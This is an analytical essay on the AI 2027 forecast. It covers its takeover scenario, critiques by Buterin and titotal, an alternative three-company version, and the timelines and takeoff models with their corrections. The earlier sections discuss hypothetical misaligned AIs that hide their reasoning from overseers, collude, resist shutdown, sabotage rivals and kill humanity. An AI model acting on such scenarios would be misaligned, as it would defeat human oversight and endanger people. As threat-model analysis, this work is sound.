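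In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race. Each swaps its AI chips for new ones that run Consensus-1, the joint successor their two AIs have designed. AI 2027 says such a deal could hold even between enemies, because a country that cheated after replacing 30% of its AIs would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as everything the other country has.

In late 2029, there are cures for most diseases, poverty is gone, and most people either pretend to do their old jobs or live on a generous basic income. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them, but they trust the AIs more with each week that passes without treachery. Early in 2030, Consensus-1 runs out of room and gets permission to expand into areas where people live. About three months later, it decides that humans are too much in the way and kills them. It stores scans of their brains for study or possible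 revival.

### When humanity loses control

The story contains three different dates that readers could take for the moment of takeover.

| Date | Situation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but humans could probably still switch it off | When do humans lose their last real chance to stay in control? |
| Late 2029 | The AIs would completely overpower humans in a conflict | By when could AI defeat humanity by force? |
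| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone | When does the AI act? |

In the story, the best date for when AI could disempower humanity is December 2027. AI 2027 calls it "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, and Lifland also put the point of no return in late 2027.

People could probably still switch Agent-5 off in December, but hardly anyone in power wants to. Senior officials are coming to depend on it, the committee considers the question of trust settled, and giving up Agent-5 would mean giving up the lead over China. The December date therefore reflects a judgement about politics as much as technology. If officials were more suspicious, humanity's last chance would last longer, perhaps until the AIs had enough robots to defend themselves.

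By late 2029, the AIs meet a stricter test for takeover, since they would win even if all of humanity resisted. AI 2027 does not say when in the previous two years this became true.

The two and a half years between December 2027 and mid-2030 puzzled Filan, because the AI is so capable and everything before then happened so fast. He suggested that the pace must depend on something other than intelligence, probably the time needed to build things in the physical world. Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic. If Agent-5 had killed everyone in December 2027, nobody would have been left to run the power stations or make new chips. Consensus-1 waits until it is extremely confident both that its attack will succeed and that it can manage without human workers.

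The AI also loses very little by waiting. Lifland mentioned an argument that an AI should hurry because a few galaxies move out of reach every year, but he considers this too small a share of the universe to matter. A bigger risk is that humans might retake control, but the AI thinks this is extremely unlikely. Lifland conceded that it is slightly strange for the AI to be very sure of its control over people but not yet sure of its own supplies. The team did not think much about the exact timing and has no strong view on it. With faster factories the killing could come well before 2030, and a more cautious AI could wait much longer, but the team thinks humans would not get another chance in either case.

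### What the later dates depend on

Besides superintelligence, these dates require alignment to fail, the AIs' reasoning to stay hidden, China to remain close behind, officials to trust the AI, the robot economy to double in about a year or less, and the American and Chinese AIs to collude.

AI 2027 offers much less support for the failure of alignment than for the speed of research. When asked how the team had decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said that misalignment was probably just the median view of its members when they started. He said he was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well. The team listed possible goals and argued about them, but had no numerical model of alignment like the one for takeoff. The 10% or 20% that Lifland recalled for Agent-4's goals is the chance of that particular set of goals, not of misalignment in general. A reader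 can therefore accept every capability date in the story and still doubt that a takeover would follow.

Many current AIs write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so overseers can read it. From March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's AIs think in lists of numbers instead, which hides their reasoning from overseers. When the authors wrote the story, they knew of no leading company that did this in its best models, but they expected it to become worthwhile by April 2027. They concede that the AIs that automate research may still think in mostly honest English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and they say the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

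Decision-makers justify nearly every bad decision by pointing to the close race. It is why the committee keeps Agent-4, the President refuses a treaty, and both militaries later rely on AI. Lifland argues, in discussing the special economic zones, that a country that refuses to let AI run its industry expects another country to do so and overtake it. If OpenBrain had a two-year lead, the committee could far more easily grant the safety team's request to shelve Agent-4 for a few months.

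AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the ability to talk anyone into anything. Its authors aren't sure that even a superintelligence could do that to a typical person. They say the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That removes one common reason to doubt the story, but it makes the plot depend more on officials wanting to believe that Agent-5 is safe.

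It is also uncertain whether misaligned AIs would collude. Lifland thought several of them could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were. Filan described a contrary argument by Guive Assadi, an earlier guest on the podcast. If AIs with different goals trade with each other under human property law, each has a reason to keep that law in force. An AI that kills humans and takes their property sets a precedent that a stronger AI may later use against it. Lifland objected that there are limits to intelligence, so AIs need not always expect a stronger successor. Filan answered that it might take a very long time to reach those limits.

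Even if all these conditions hold, human extinction in mid-2030 would not necessarily follow. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and says that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Keeping people alive would take only a small share of Consensus-1's resources. It could move them out of the way and accept a slightly slower buildup. It might do so because it cares about them a tiny bit, or because it hopes to gain from distant aliens who do. But it would also have reasons to kill them, since humans are a nuisance and pose a small risk. These odds assume that humans have already lost control to a misaligned AI, so the authors' overall estimates of the chance of extinction have to be lower.

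### Would defences improve too?

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a response to AI 2027 that questioned whether the AI could wipe out humanity at the end of the story. He expected AI to progress more slowly than AI 2027 predicts, but he accepted its timeline for most of the piece. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the piece and answered it passage by passage.

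Buterin thought that a biological attack would probably not kill everyone. His main complaint was that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same, even though medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest can surely equip buildings with sensors and air filters by then. He made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion.

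He expected a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people did. His defences also depended on conditions such as the police and the military not all answering to the same AI, and people having good tools to protect themselves from manipulation. He concluded that it is risky to assume the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned.

Kokotajlo conceded a fair amount of this. He thinks what really happens will be "a lot less... clean" than the story, which the team had to keep short and simple, and he could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive attack. He also agreed that later dates would leave more time to build defences, and that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous.

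But he did not think defences would save humanity in the race ending, because almost everyone able to develop advanced ones would be working with the same misaligned AIs. He imagined that during 2028 the leading AI companies would absorb their competitors, form partnerships with them or drive them out of business. The AIs could then fund impressive protective projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. Surviving the first attack would not be enough. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack, but it would still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

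This is a good answer to Buterin on the story's own terms, but it shifts the disagreement to whether a capable and trustworthy rival AI would exist in time to help. If Kokotajlo is right, the outcome depends on that and hardly at all on how well air filters work.

Kokotajlo doubted that a rival six months behind could win. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the lead, but at least one would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, whose economic model of takeoff was discussed earlier, replied that a six-month delay seems fine when physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. The story partly supports him, since its superintelligence takes two and a half years to prepare for takeover. But a rival could use that time only if the leading AI did not sabotage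 it.

Davidson also thought an AI that held back on defensive research would risk exposure. OpenBrain could ask it for the 50 most promising ideas, ask human experts for their own 50, and get suspicious if the AI had missed a great one. Kokotajlo compared this to the public's position towards OpenAI. He said experts could easily list reforms that would stop the company from gaining too much power, but OpenAI is not making most of them, and there is no consensus that this proves bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, objected that a company has much more leverage over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if the company's entire staff distrusted the AI, but he was picturing a company whose leaders trust it and where only a few junior employees are worried.

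Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them would not make a deal with humans and expose the others. Humans can back their promises with courts and contracts, whereas an AI that is lying to seize power gives its partners little reason to believe it. Finnveden replied that people were less than 50% likely to credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so could prevent a takeover. He also doubted that people could tell which AI was telling the truth once all of them were far smarter than humans.

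### Three American companies instead of one

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, and predicted that Buterin would run into problems. About half a year later, Steven Veld, a research scholar working with the AI Futures Project, wrote a version that changes one of the assumptions Kokotajlo and Buterin had argued about. In it, three American companies are almost level. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped choose its events and consider them at least plausible.

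AI 2027 has a single dominant company partly because of when the team started writing. Lifland said on AXRP that OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, so the team assumed that one company would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing that part of the scenario would have affected the whole story. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could probably have foreseen this.

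In the new scenario, OpenBrain has two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind at the start of 2027. OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned as before, but this time it resists when the company threatens to shut it down. Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning readable for longer than the others and ends up with an aligned AI, Elara-3.

The rivals make it easier to give up Agent-4, because the United States can carry on with another AI that is almost as good, whereas in the race ending shelving Agent-4 could hand the lead to China. After the leak in October, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. The results are ambiguous but suggest that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President has OpenBrain shut it down.

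The shutdown doesn't end the danger, because Agent-4 has already formed an alliance with China's leading AI, called Deep-2 in this version. Copies of it spread abroad, and more than a dozen governments that fear American dominance start to use it. By December the two misaligned AIs have gained influence over a good deal of military technology. But they give themselves only about a 10% chance of taking over the world and expect to fall behind as Elara-3 improves, so they negotiate a deal. Humanity keeps the Earth, Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies.

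A public treaty accompanies this largely secret bargain. To enforce it, countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power at the beginning of 2028, then gradually restore it with new chips that run a shared AI, again called Consensus-1. At the end of 2028, they replace the ban on AI development with a speed limit. Nobody releases a weapon in 2030, and humans go on to settle other planets.

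In the race ending, Consensus-1 becomes more secure every month, so it can delay its betrayal until it has all the robots it needs. Veld's version includes an aligned rival, Elara-3. Delay favours Elara-3, so the misaligned AIs can't wait, and the confrontation comes in December 2027, long before any AI could manage without people. A close race could therefore bring the conflict forward while making human survival more likely.

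Veld kept the original's calendar to avoid changing too many things at once, so the scenario is not evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. He thinks events would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, as long as the takeoff was similarly fast.

The better outcome also depends on Veld's assumptions that alignment is slightly easier than in the original and that the American government is somewhat more competent. If Elara-3 had been misaligned as well, three AIs could have divided everything among themselves, as Finnveden feared. Lifland expects a close race to have drawbacks of its own, since companies that distrust each other may cut more corners. If the government favoured one company, that company might still crush the others.

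Veld thinks the bargain could plausibly break down. He chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to work out. In the version where it breaks down, Agent-4 and Deep-2 attempt a takeover, and a world war follows.

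## The April 2025 forecast of the superhuman coder and its first corrections

The takeoff forecast starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the argument for that date is in a separate supplement, *Timelines Forecast*. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built two models to estimate when a leading company would have such an AI, and forecasters from FutureSearch ran one of the models with their own numbers. Nikola Jurkovic was a part-time intern at METR at the time.

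| Median for the superhuman coder (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The story's date is early even compared with the models, whose medians with Lifland's numbers were August 2027 and December 2028. Both models also assume that no catastrophe, government slowdown or major supply problem interferes.

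### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI that Anthropic released in February 2025. It had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks. The forecasters estimated what horizon a superhuman coder would need and how long AIs would take to reach it.

They disagreed widely about the horizon needed. Lifland thought an AI that could reliably do six-month projects at a real company could probably replace its coders. But METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and the people METR timed were neither the very best experts nor familiar with the code. On problems from METR's own code, such outsiders took 5 to 18 times longer than METR's staff. An AI could therefore have a six-month horizon on METR's tasks and still be far from able to do six-month projects at a company. To allow for this, Lifland raised the requirement to ten years,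 with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic put it at about a month and a half, partly because the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when METR scored them the way it scores AIs.

METR found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9.

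They also had to decide whether the doublings would keep the same pace. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they would, a 45% chance that they would speed up, and a 10% chance that they would slow down. In the second case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the third it takes 10% more. Forecasters call the accelerating curve superexponential because it grows faster than an exponential.

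### How much the shape of the curve matters

The two main curves start close together, then separate quickly. In this table, the starting point is 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 23 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 256 hours (about 1.6 working months) | 45 months | 29 months |
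| 16 | 16,384 hours (about 8 working years) | 72 months | 37 months |
| 30 | about 134,000 working years | 135 months | 43 months |

On the accelerating curve, n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months, at which point the curve reaches an infinite time horizon. Raising the horizon a superhuman coder needs from ten years to a thousand therefore adds only a few months, compared with two and a half years on the steady curve.

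The model makes three more adjustments to get a date. An AI with a long enough horizon may still be too slow or expensive to count as a superhuman coder, so the model adds about four months for fixing that. It also accounts for AI speeding up the research along the way. Lifland assumed that the progress multiplier would rise from 1.1 to 8.5 by the time the superhuman coder arrives, higher than the 5 in the takeoff forecast. Finally, the model subtracts about a month because companies have better AIs internally than the ones they have released.

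With Lifland's median for every quantity, the time horizon has to double 16.3 times. That takes 73 months on the steady curve and 37 on the accelerating one. Adding four months for cost and speed brings the totals to 77 and 41. Help from AI then cuts both totals almost in half, and subtracting the last month leaves 39 and 20. Counted from April 2025, those months put the superhuman coder in about July 2028 on the steady curve and about December 2026 on the accelerating one.

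The choice of curve therefore moves the date by about a year and a half. Lifland considered the two curves equally likely, and his published median of August 2027 falls between the dates they give. The story's date of March 2027 is close to the one from the accelerating curve, so a reader who rejects that curve has good reason to expect the superhuman coder later.

### From a benchmark to real work

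Lifland put much more weight on the other model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. In a typical task, an AI writes a script to train a model or makes code run faster, and a program scores the result. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one in which an AI could succeed by luck and another in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

On these tasks, the median person scored 0.12 with two hours and 0.66 with eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as solved at a score of 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could average. They fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of around 2 to past scores, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. Each forecaster then adjusted that date by judgement. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025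 to January 2031.

An AI that solves RE-Bench is still far from doing an engineer's job, so the model adds time for the gaps between the benchmark and the job. The forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
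| Working without tests or a precise brief | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. Help from AI shortens these times, reducing Lifland's 43 months to roughly 22 calendar months.

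Much of the disagreement with FutureSearch is about feedback. On RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time, and AIs did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Real research rarely offers such a score. Lifland guessed that an AI able to handle very long projects would already have most of the skills it needs to work without that feedback. But he also wrote that he had repeatedly been surprised by how fast AIs improved on easily checked tasks and by how little this changed real work, which seems to support FutureSearch's longer estimate.

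The list of gaps may also be incomplete. A critic quoted in the LessWrong post *Comments on AI 2027* argued that forecasts of this kind have a poor record, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and keep discovering new gaps after AIs close the old ones. The post replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding, but accepted chess as a warning, since people once thought an AI would need general intelligence to master it. The model includes a gap for anything the forecasters had missed. Lifland estimated that it would take five and a half months to close and FutureSearch almost fifteen, though neither had much to base the number on.

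The same critic thought the model was too optimistic about what happens if no superhuman coder arrives by 2028. The model halves the growth rate of computing power from 2029 and that of the human contribution to research from about 2028, but both still grow exponentially.

### Lifland's own median of 2030

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), Lifland explained that his median was later than either model's mostly because he expected factors he had not modelled to cause more delays than speedups. He said this expectation had been right so far. He also saw some evidence for an earlier date, because many researchers at the leading companies thought AGI in 2027 was plausible.

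FutureSearch made a similar adjustment of about a year and gave more specific reasons. Its post *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* mentions government intervention, a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and trouble at the AI companies, such as OpenAI losing a lawsuit over its restructuring. Companies might also not focus fully on superhuman coding.

Lifland's later date is easier to defend than the precise numbers in either model. A model built from a list of necessary steps tends to miss delays that nobody thought to list. But he chose the size of his adjustment by judgement, so it is hard to check.

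### titotal's critique of the curve

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the two models. titotal mainly criticized the accelerating curve, which had a large effect on the date but very little support. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to the recent speedup in METR's data, and to an intuition that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than from one-day to two-day tasks. They had also argued that the true trend might accelerate more than it appeared to, because companies now released their AIs sooner after training them.

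That last argument supports the opposite conclusion. If companies used to wait longer to release their AIs, the older AIs existed earlier than METR's graph suggests, and progress since then has been slower than it looks. The authors withdrew the argument and agreed that their thinking about the curve had been underdeveloped, and that the recent speedup was not strong evidence for it.

But they defended the curve itself, and by December they thought they should have given it more than 45%, for two reasons. First, an AI that beats human coders at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. Second, very long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, so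 an AI that gets better at these should improve at many long tasks at once.

The first argument is sound if one accepts the premise about superhuman AI, but it does not show when the acceleration begins. If it began only far above a horizon of ten years, it would not affect the date of the superhuman coder. The authors consider this conceivable but unlikely. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration becomes substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. He also estimated how hard different doublings would be. His estimates implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last as tasks go from hours to weeks, and about 30% easier as they go from weeks to years. By these estimates, the original 10% is too fast at the start and too slow later.

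titotal pressed the point with an example. With the median numbers, AIs go from a horizon of 1,000 working years to one of 10,000 in about five weeks, even without any help from AI in the research. An AI that works 30 times faster than a human would need 33 years just to finish one of the thousand-year tasks, so it is hard to see what could happen in those five weeks to make it so much more reliable. Lifland and Jurkovic's model stops well before such horizons, at least with their median requirements. Even so, the example is a good reason not to take the upper part of the curve literally.

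The curve's limit of 45 months depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still reach infinity at the same time. titotal took this as a sign that something was wrong, since a forecast based on AI progress should depend on how good AI already is.

The authors replied that if doublings get easier as AIs improve, anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the initial doubling time. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each takes 10% less time than the last and the doubling time at the end is 4.5 months, the first takes 16 years and all of them together take about 160. With the doubling time adjusted this way, the forecast does depend on the starting horizon.

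This answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on two uncertain numbers. If the first doubling took seven months, as in METR's longer trend, the limit would be 70 months instead of 45. If instead each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the limit would be 90 months. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for uncertainty in the doubling time, but the April model shortened each doubling by exactly 10% in every accelerating run.

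Past data cannot settle the question either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. AI 2027's authors said they liked this part of the critique and would have been happy to publish it themselves.

### A mistake in the speedup from AI

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025, to see whether it matched what had already happened. It did not. For earlier years it gave a progress multiplier below 1, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. The forecasters themselves believed that AI had sped research up slightly.

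The cause was a programming error. Lifland had meant the speedup itself to grow exponentially, so that going from 10% to 20% faster was as hard as going from 20% to 40%. A multiplier of 1.1 is a speedup of 0.1, and a multiplier of 8.5 is a speedup of 7.5. Halfway between them, the speedup should be the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or 0.87, which gives a multiplier of 1.87. The code used the multipliers instead of the speedups, which gave a multiplier of 3.06. As a result, AI in the model helped a lot with research long before Lifland thought it would.

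The authors accepted this criticism in full. Correcting the error moved the model's median about nine months later. When run backwards, the accelerating curve now fitted METR's past results much better, while the steady curve fitted them worse. The authors admitted that the accelerating curve's good fit was largely luck, as they had not checked it before publication. They had expected the steady curve to fit poorly, because its doubling time is faster than the long-term trend.

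titotal was harsh about the RE-Bench model too. The authors had chosen the ceiling of the S-shaped curve themselves, and the date in the simulation was each forecaster's own estimate instead of the curve's result. They defended both choices as reasonable uses of judgement, though they agreed they should have explained them more clearly. They also largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and dropped it from their next model. So the model that Lifland had trusted more turned out to contain the part that the authors found easiest to give up.

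### The graph that did not come from the model

AI 2027 includes a graph of time horizons rising from seconds to years by March 2027, with each doubling 15% easier than the last. Many readers took this curve for the forecast. titotal pointed out that neither of the two models had produced the curve, and that the time-horizon model used 10% instead of 15%.

The authors conceded this. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve to show roughly how AI progresses in the story, with the higher percentage standing in for AI's help with research. He had planned to replace it with a real run of the model, but ran out of time. While preparing their reply, the authors found that the curve did not match its description either. Another programming error had made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The curve therefore rose too steeply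 in 2025, though it was in a similar place at the start of 2027.

Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared the graph as evidence. When OpenAI's new models landed near the curve, both presented this as modest support for the forecast, and Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call. titotal objected that the match could not support the model, because the model had not produced the curve.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* apologises for the graph but argues that the mistake made the evidence look weaker. A typical run of the real model had lower time horizons in 2025, so the new results would have beaten it instead of matching it. The point about the direction of the evidence is fair, but a few fast results are weak evidence on whether doublings will keep getting shorter. The authors agreed that the results were minor evidence, mostly about speed.

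A single model's result does little to show which trend is right. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. The implied doubling time is about seven months if measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, in line with the slow trend, but about four months if measured from the start of the simulation in April, in line with the fast one.

In December the authors published a corrected version of the graph, labelled as edited, that keeps the original curve and adds runs from the actual model.

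### How far the corrections moved the date

The largest correction came before titotal's critique. On 7 May 2025, Lifland updated the supplement based on suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The update moved the time-horizon model's median 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps model's median 15 months later, from December 2028 to March 2030.

| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model |
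|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Acceleration more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |
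| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |

The figures do not add up exactly because each comes from a separate set of simulations. More than half of the shift in the time-horizon model came from assuming that research gets harder as it advances, so extra help from AI adds less progress than before.

The correction to AI's speedup added a further nine months and moved the time-horizon model's median to November 2029, more than two years later than in April and 32 months after the date in the story. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

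The authors call a shift of this size normal in a young field, and say the corrected model still leaves 2027 a serious possibility. A 30% chance is serious, but the original model had made 2027 or earlier slightly more likely than not. These results also come from one model with one forecaster's numbers. Lifland's own forecast moved later too, partly because of the corrections. In April his median for the superhuman coder was 2030, with AGI about a year later. By July his median for AGI was 2033. Later checks found more mistakes, including one in his estimate of how soon AI would become fast and cheap enough.

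titotal thought that nobody should make important decisions based on a model with so little evidence behind it, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed with the recommendation but argued that people cannot avoid having a forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a high cost now for benefits spread over a whole career. Ignoring AI in that decision amounts to assuming that it will arrive late. That is a good reason to think about dates, and even to put rough numbers on them, but it does not make this particular model reliable. The authors seem to have accepted part of titotal's complaint, because in December they gave this forecast the same warning about intuitive judgement as the takeoff forecast.

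titotal examined only the date of the superhuman coder. The takeoff forecast starts from that milestone and uses different estimates, so an error in one does not automatically carry over to the other. The mistake in AI's speedup, for example, would hardly matter there. Halfway between the takeoff forecast's multipliers of 5 and 25, the faulty formula gives 11.2 and the intended one gives 10.8. The questions about alignment and political trust, on which the takeover depends, do not enter either of the April models at all.

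## The model of December 2025: later coding automation, slower takeoff

The April 2025 forecasts used one set of estimates for the arrival of the superhuman coder and another for the takeoff, and the two were not always consistent. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both with the AI Futures Model, a single set of equations covering the period from the present to superintelligence. With Lifland's numbers, it predicts a superhuman coder about five years later than his time-horizon model did, and usually a slower takeoff afterward.

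### A loop of three equations

- Research effort = research taste × experiment throughput
- dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort
- Effective compute = training compute × S

Experiment throughput is the rate at which a company can run experiments with its coders and chips. Research taste is how much the company gets out of each experiment. S is the efficiency of its software, and the second equation gives how fast S grows. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

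Dividing the second equation by S gives the percentage growth rate, which is research effort divided by S^β. In the model's median case β is 0.315, so once the software is ten times as efficient, the company needs about 2.1 times (10^0.315) as much research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

The loop closes because AIs trained with more effective compute are better at coding and have better research taste, which raises research effort again. Growth in chips and human staff comes from outside the loop, and the authors forecast it separately. The same equations apply throughout each run, but the authors divide it into three stages because different parts of the loop drive progress at different times.

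### Automating coding

The first stage ends with the automated coder (AC). The model uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an AC takes. The authors plot METR's time-horizon trend against effective compute and extend it to the horizon they think an AC needs. Lifland's median for that horizon is 125 years of human work, compared with the ten years he required of a superhuman coder in April.

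AI does some of the coding before that point. An S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute, starting from an estimate for today's AIs and reaching 100% at the AC. The model treats tasks as poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks that still need humans limit how much coding gets done. With the model's default setting, if AI does half of the tasks in unlimited quantity and the human coders all move to the other half, the company gets 2.8 times as much coding done. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the company gets 32 times as much done.

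Research speeds up by much less than coding labour grows. Doubling the number of coders does not halve the time a project takes, so the model by default takes the square root of the increase, which turns 2.8 into 1.7 and 32 into 5.6. Experiments also need chips, which limits how much faster research could go even with unlimited coding labour. The authors are very unsure of this limit, and their 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times. They estimate that the AIs of late 2025 helped companies about as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. With Lifland's median settings, that made software research only about 10% faster.

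### Automating research taste

The second stage runs from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human's. The model sets the taste of a company's median researcher at 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment.

In the model, an AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold. AIs replace the human researchers whose taste they surpass. The company's average taste therefore improves slowly at first, when AIs replace only the weakest researchers, and then much faster. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AC's taste already is, and how quickly taste improves from there.

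In the third stage, AIs do all the research, and progress continues until it approaches the limits of intelligence. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is 9.3 standard deviations above the median researcher. If taste keeps multiplying at the same rate, an SIAR gets about 51 times (3.7³) as much out of an experiment as the median researcher.

Thomas Kwa of METR, who wrote its note on a simpler model, said he had no idea whether someone that far above the median would really have 50 times better ideas. Lifland replied that the model also caps taste, so growth eventually slows, and that the assumption seems reasonable near the human range. He had surveyed 12 people, whose answers implied that each standard deviation adds about as much at the top as in the middle, though he advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". The survey cannot show what happens at nine standard deviations, because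 nobody has ever worked at that level.

The model is even rougher about abilities outside research. The authors derive the dates of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence (ASI) from research ability, using a conversion they call very rough. The model's AC dates therefore deserve more trust than its ASI dates.

### Where the five years came from

To explain the later date, the authors compared single runs with every parameter at Lifland's median. The old time-horizon model gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizons follow the accelerating curve, and the new model gives December 2031. (On the old model's steady curve the coder arrives in September 2028, and the gap shrinks to 3.25 years. This is why the group speaks of a shift of three to five years.)

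| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the chips that experiments need | 1 year |

Part of the largest item is that the April model neglected diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled researchers' speed, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. The authors say they had not noticed they were making this assumption.

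The new model also predicts that AI will speed up research less in the years before full automation. Half of that difference comes from the programming error in AI's speedup, described earlier. The rest comes from how the old model interpolated the speedup between the present and the superhuman coder, which was more optimistic than the new model even when coded correctly.

The last two items are that the authors now expect the leading company's chips and staff to grow more slowly, and that they treat experiments as needing both labour and chips. The April model counted only labour.

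The AI Futures Project acknowledges that new evidence contributed less to the delay than these changes to the model. About 0.6 years of the delay came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's old median settings predicted. That figure may be an overestimate, because the comparison ignored the strong 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Most of the delay is therefore a correction to an overly optimistic April model and provides little evidence about whether AI progress had slowed.

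The comparison starts from the April version, but Lifland's corrections during 2025 had already moved the old model's median to November 2029. The new model adds only two to three years to that corrected date.

The comparison looks similar across the full range of runs. The new median date for the superhuman coder is about five years later than the old one, and the new model gives only a 9% chance that the coder arrives before the old median.

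### Why takeoff became slower

A fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI's abilities to take less time than the last, which in economists' models means an r above 1. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate r mainly from gains in computing efficiency.

The AI Futures Project focuses on research taste instead, because it expects taste to drive any such acceleration. It asks whether progress would still speed up if AI did all the research and its taste kept improving, with no further gains from coding or chips. It calls such a speedup a taste-only singularity.

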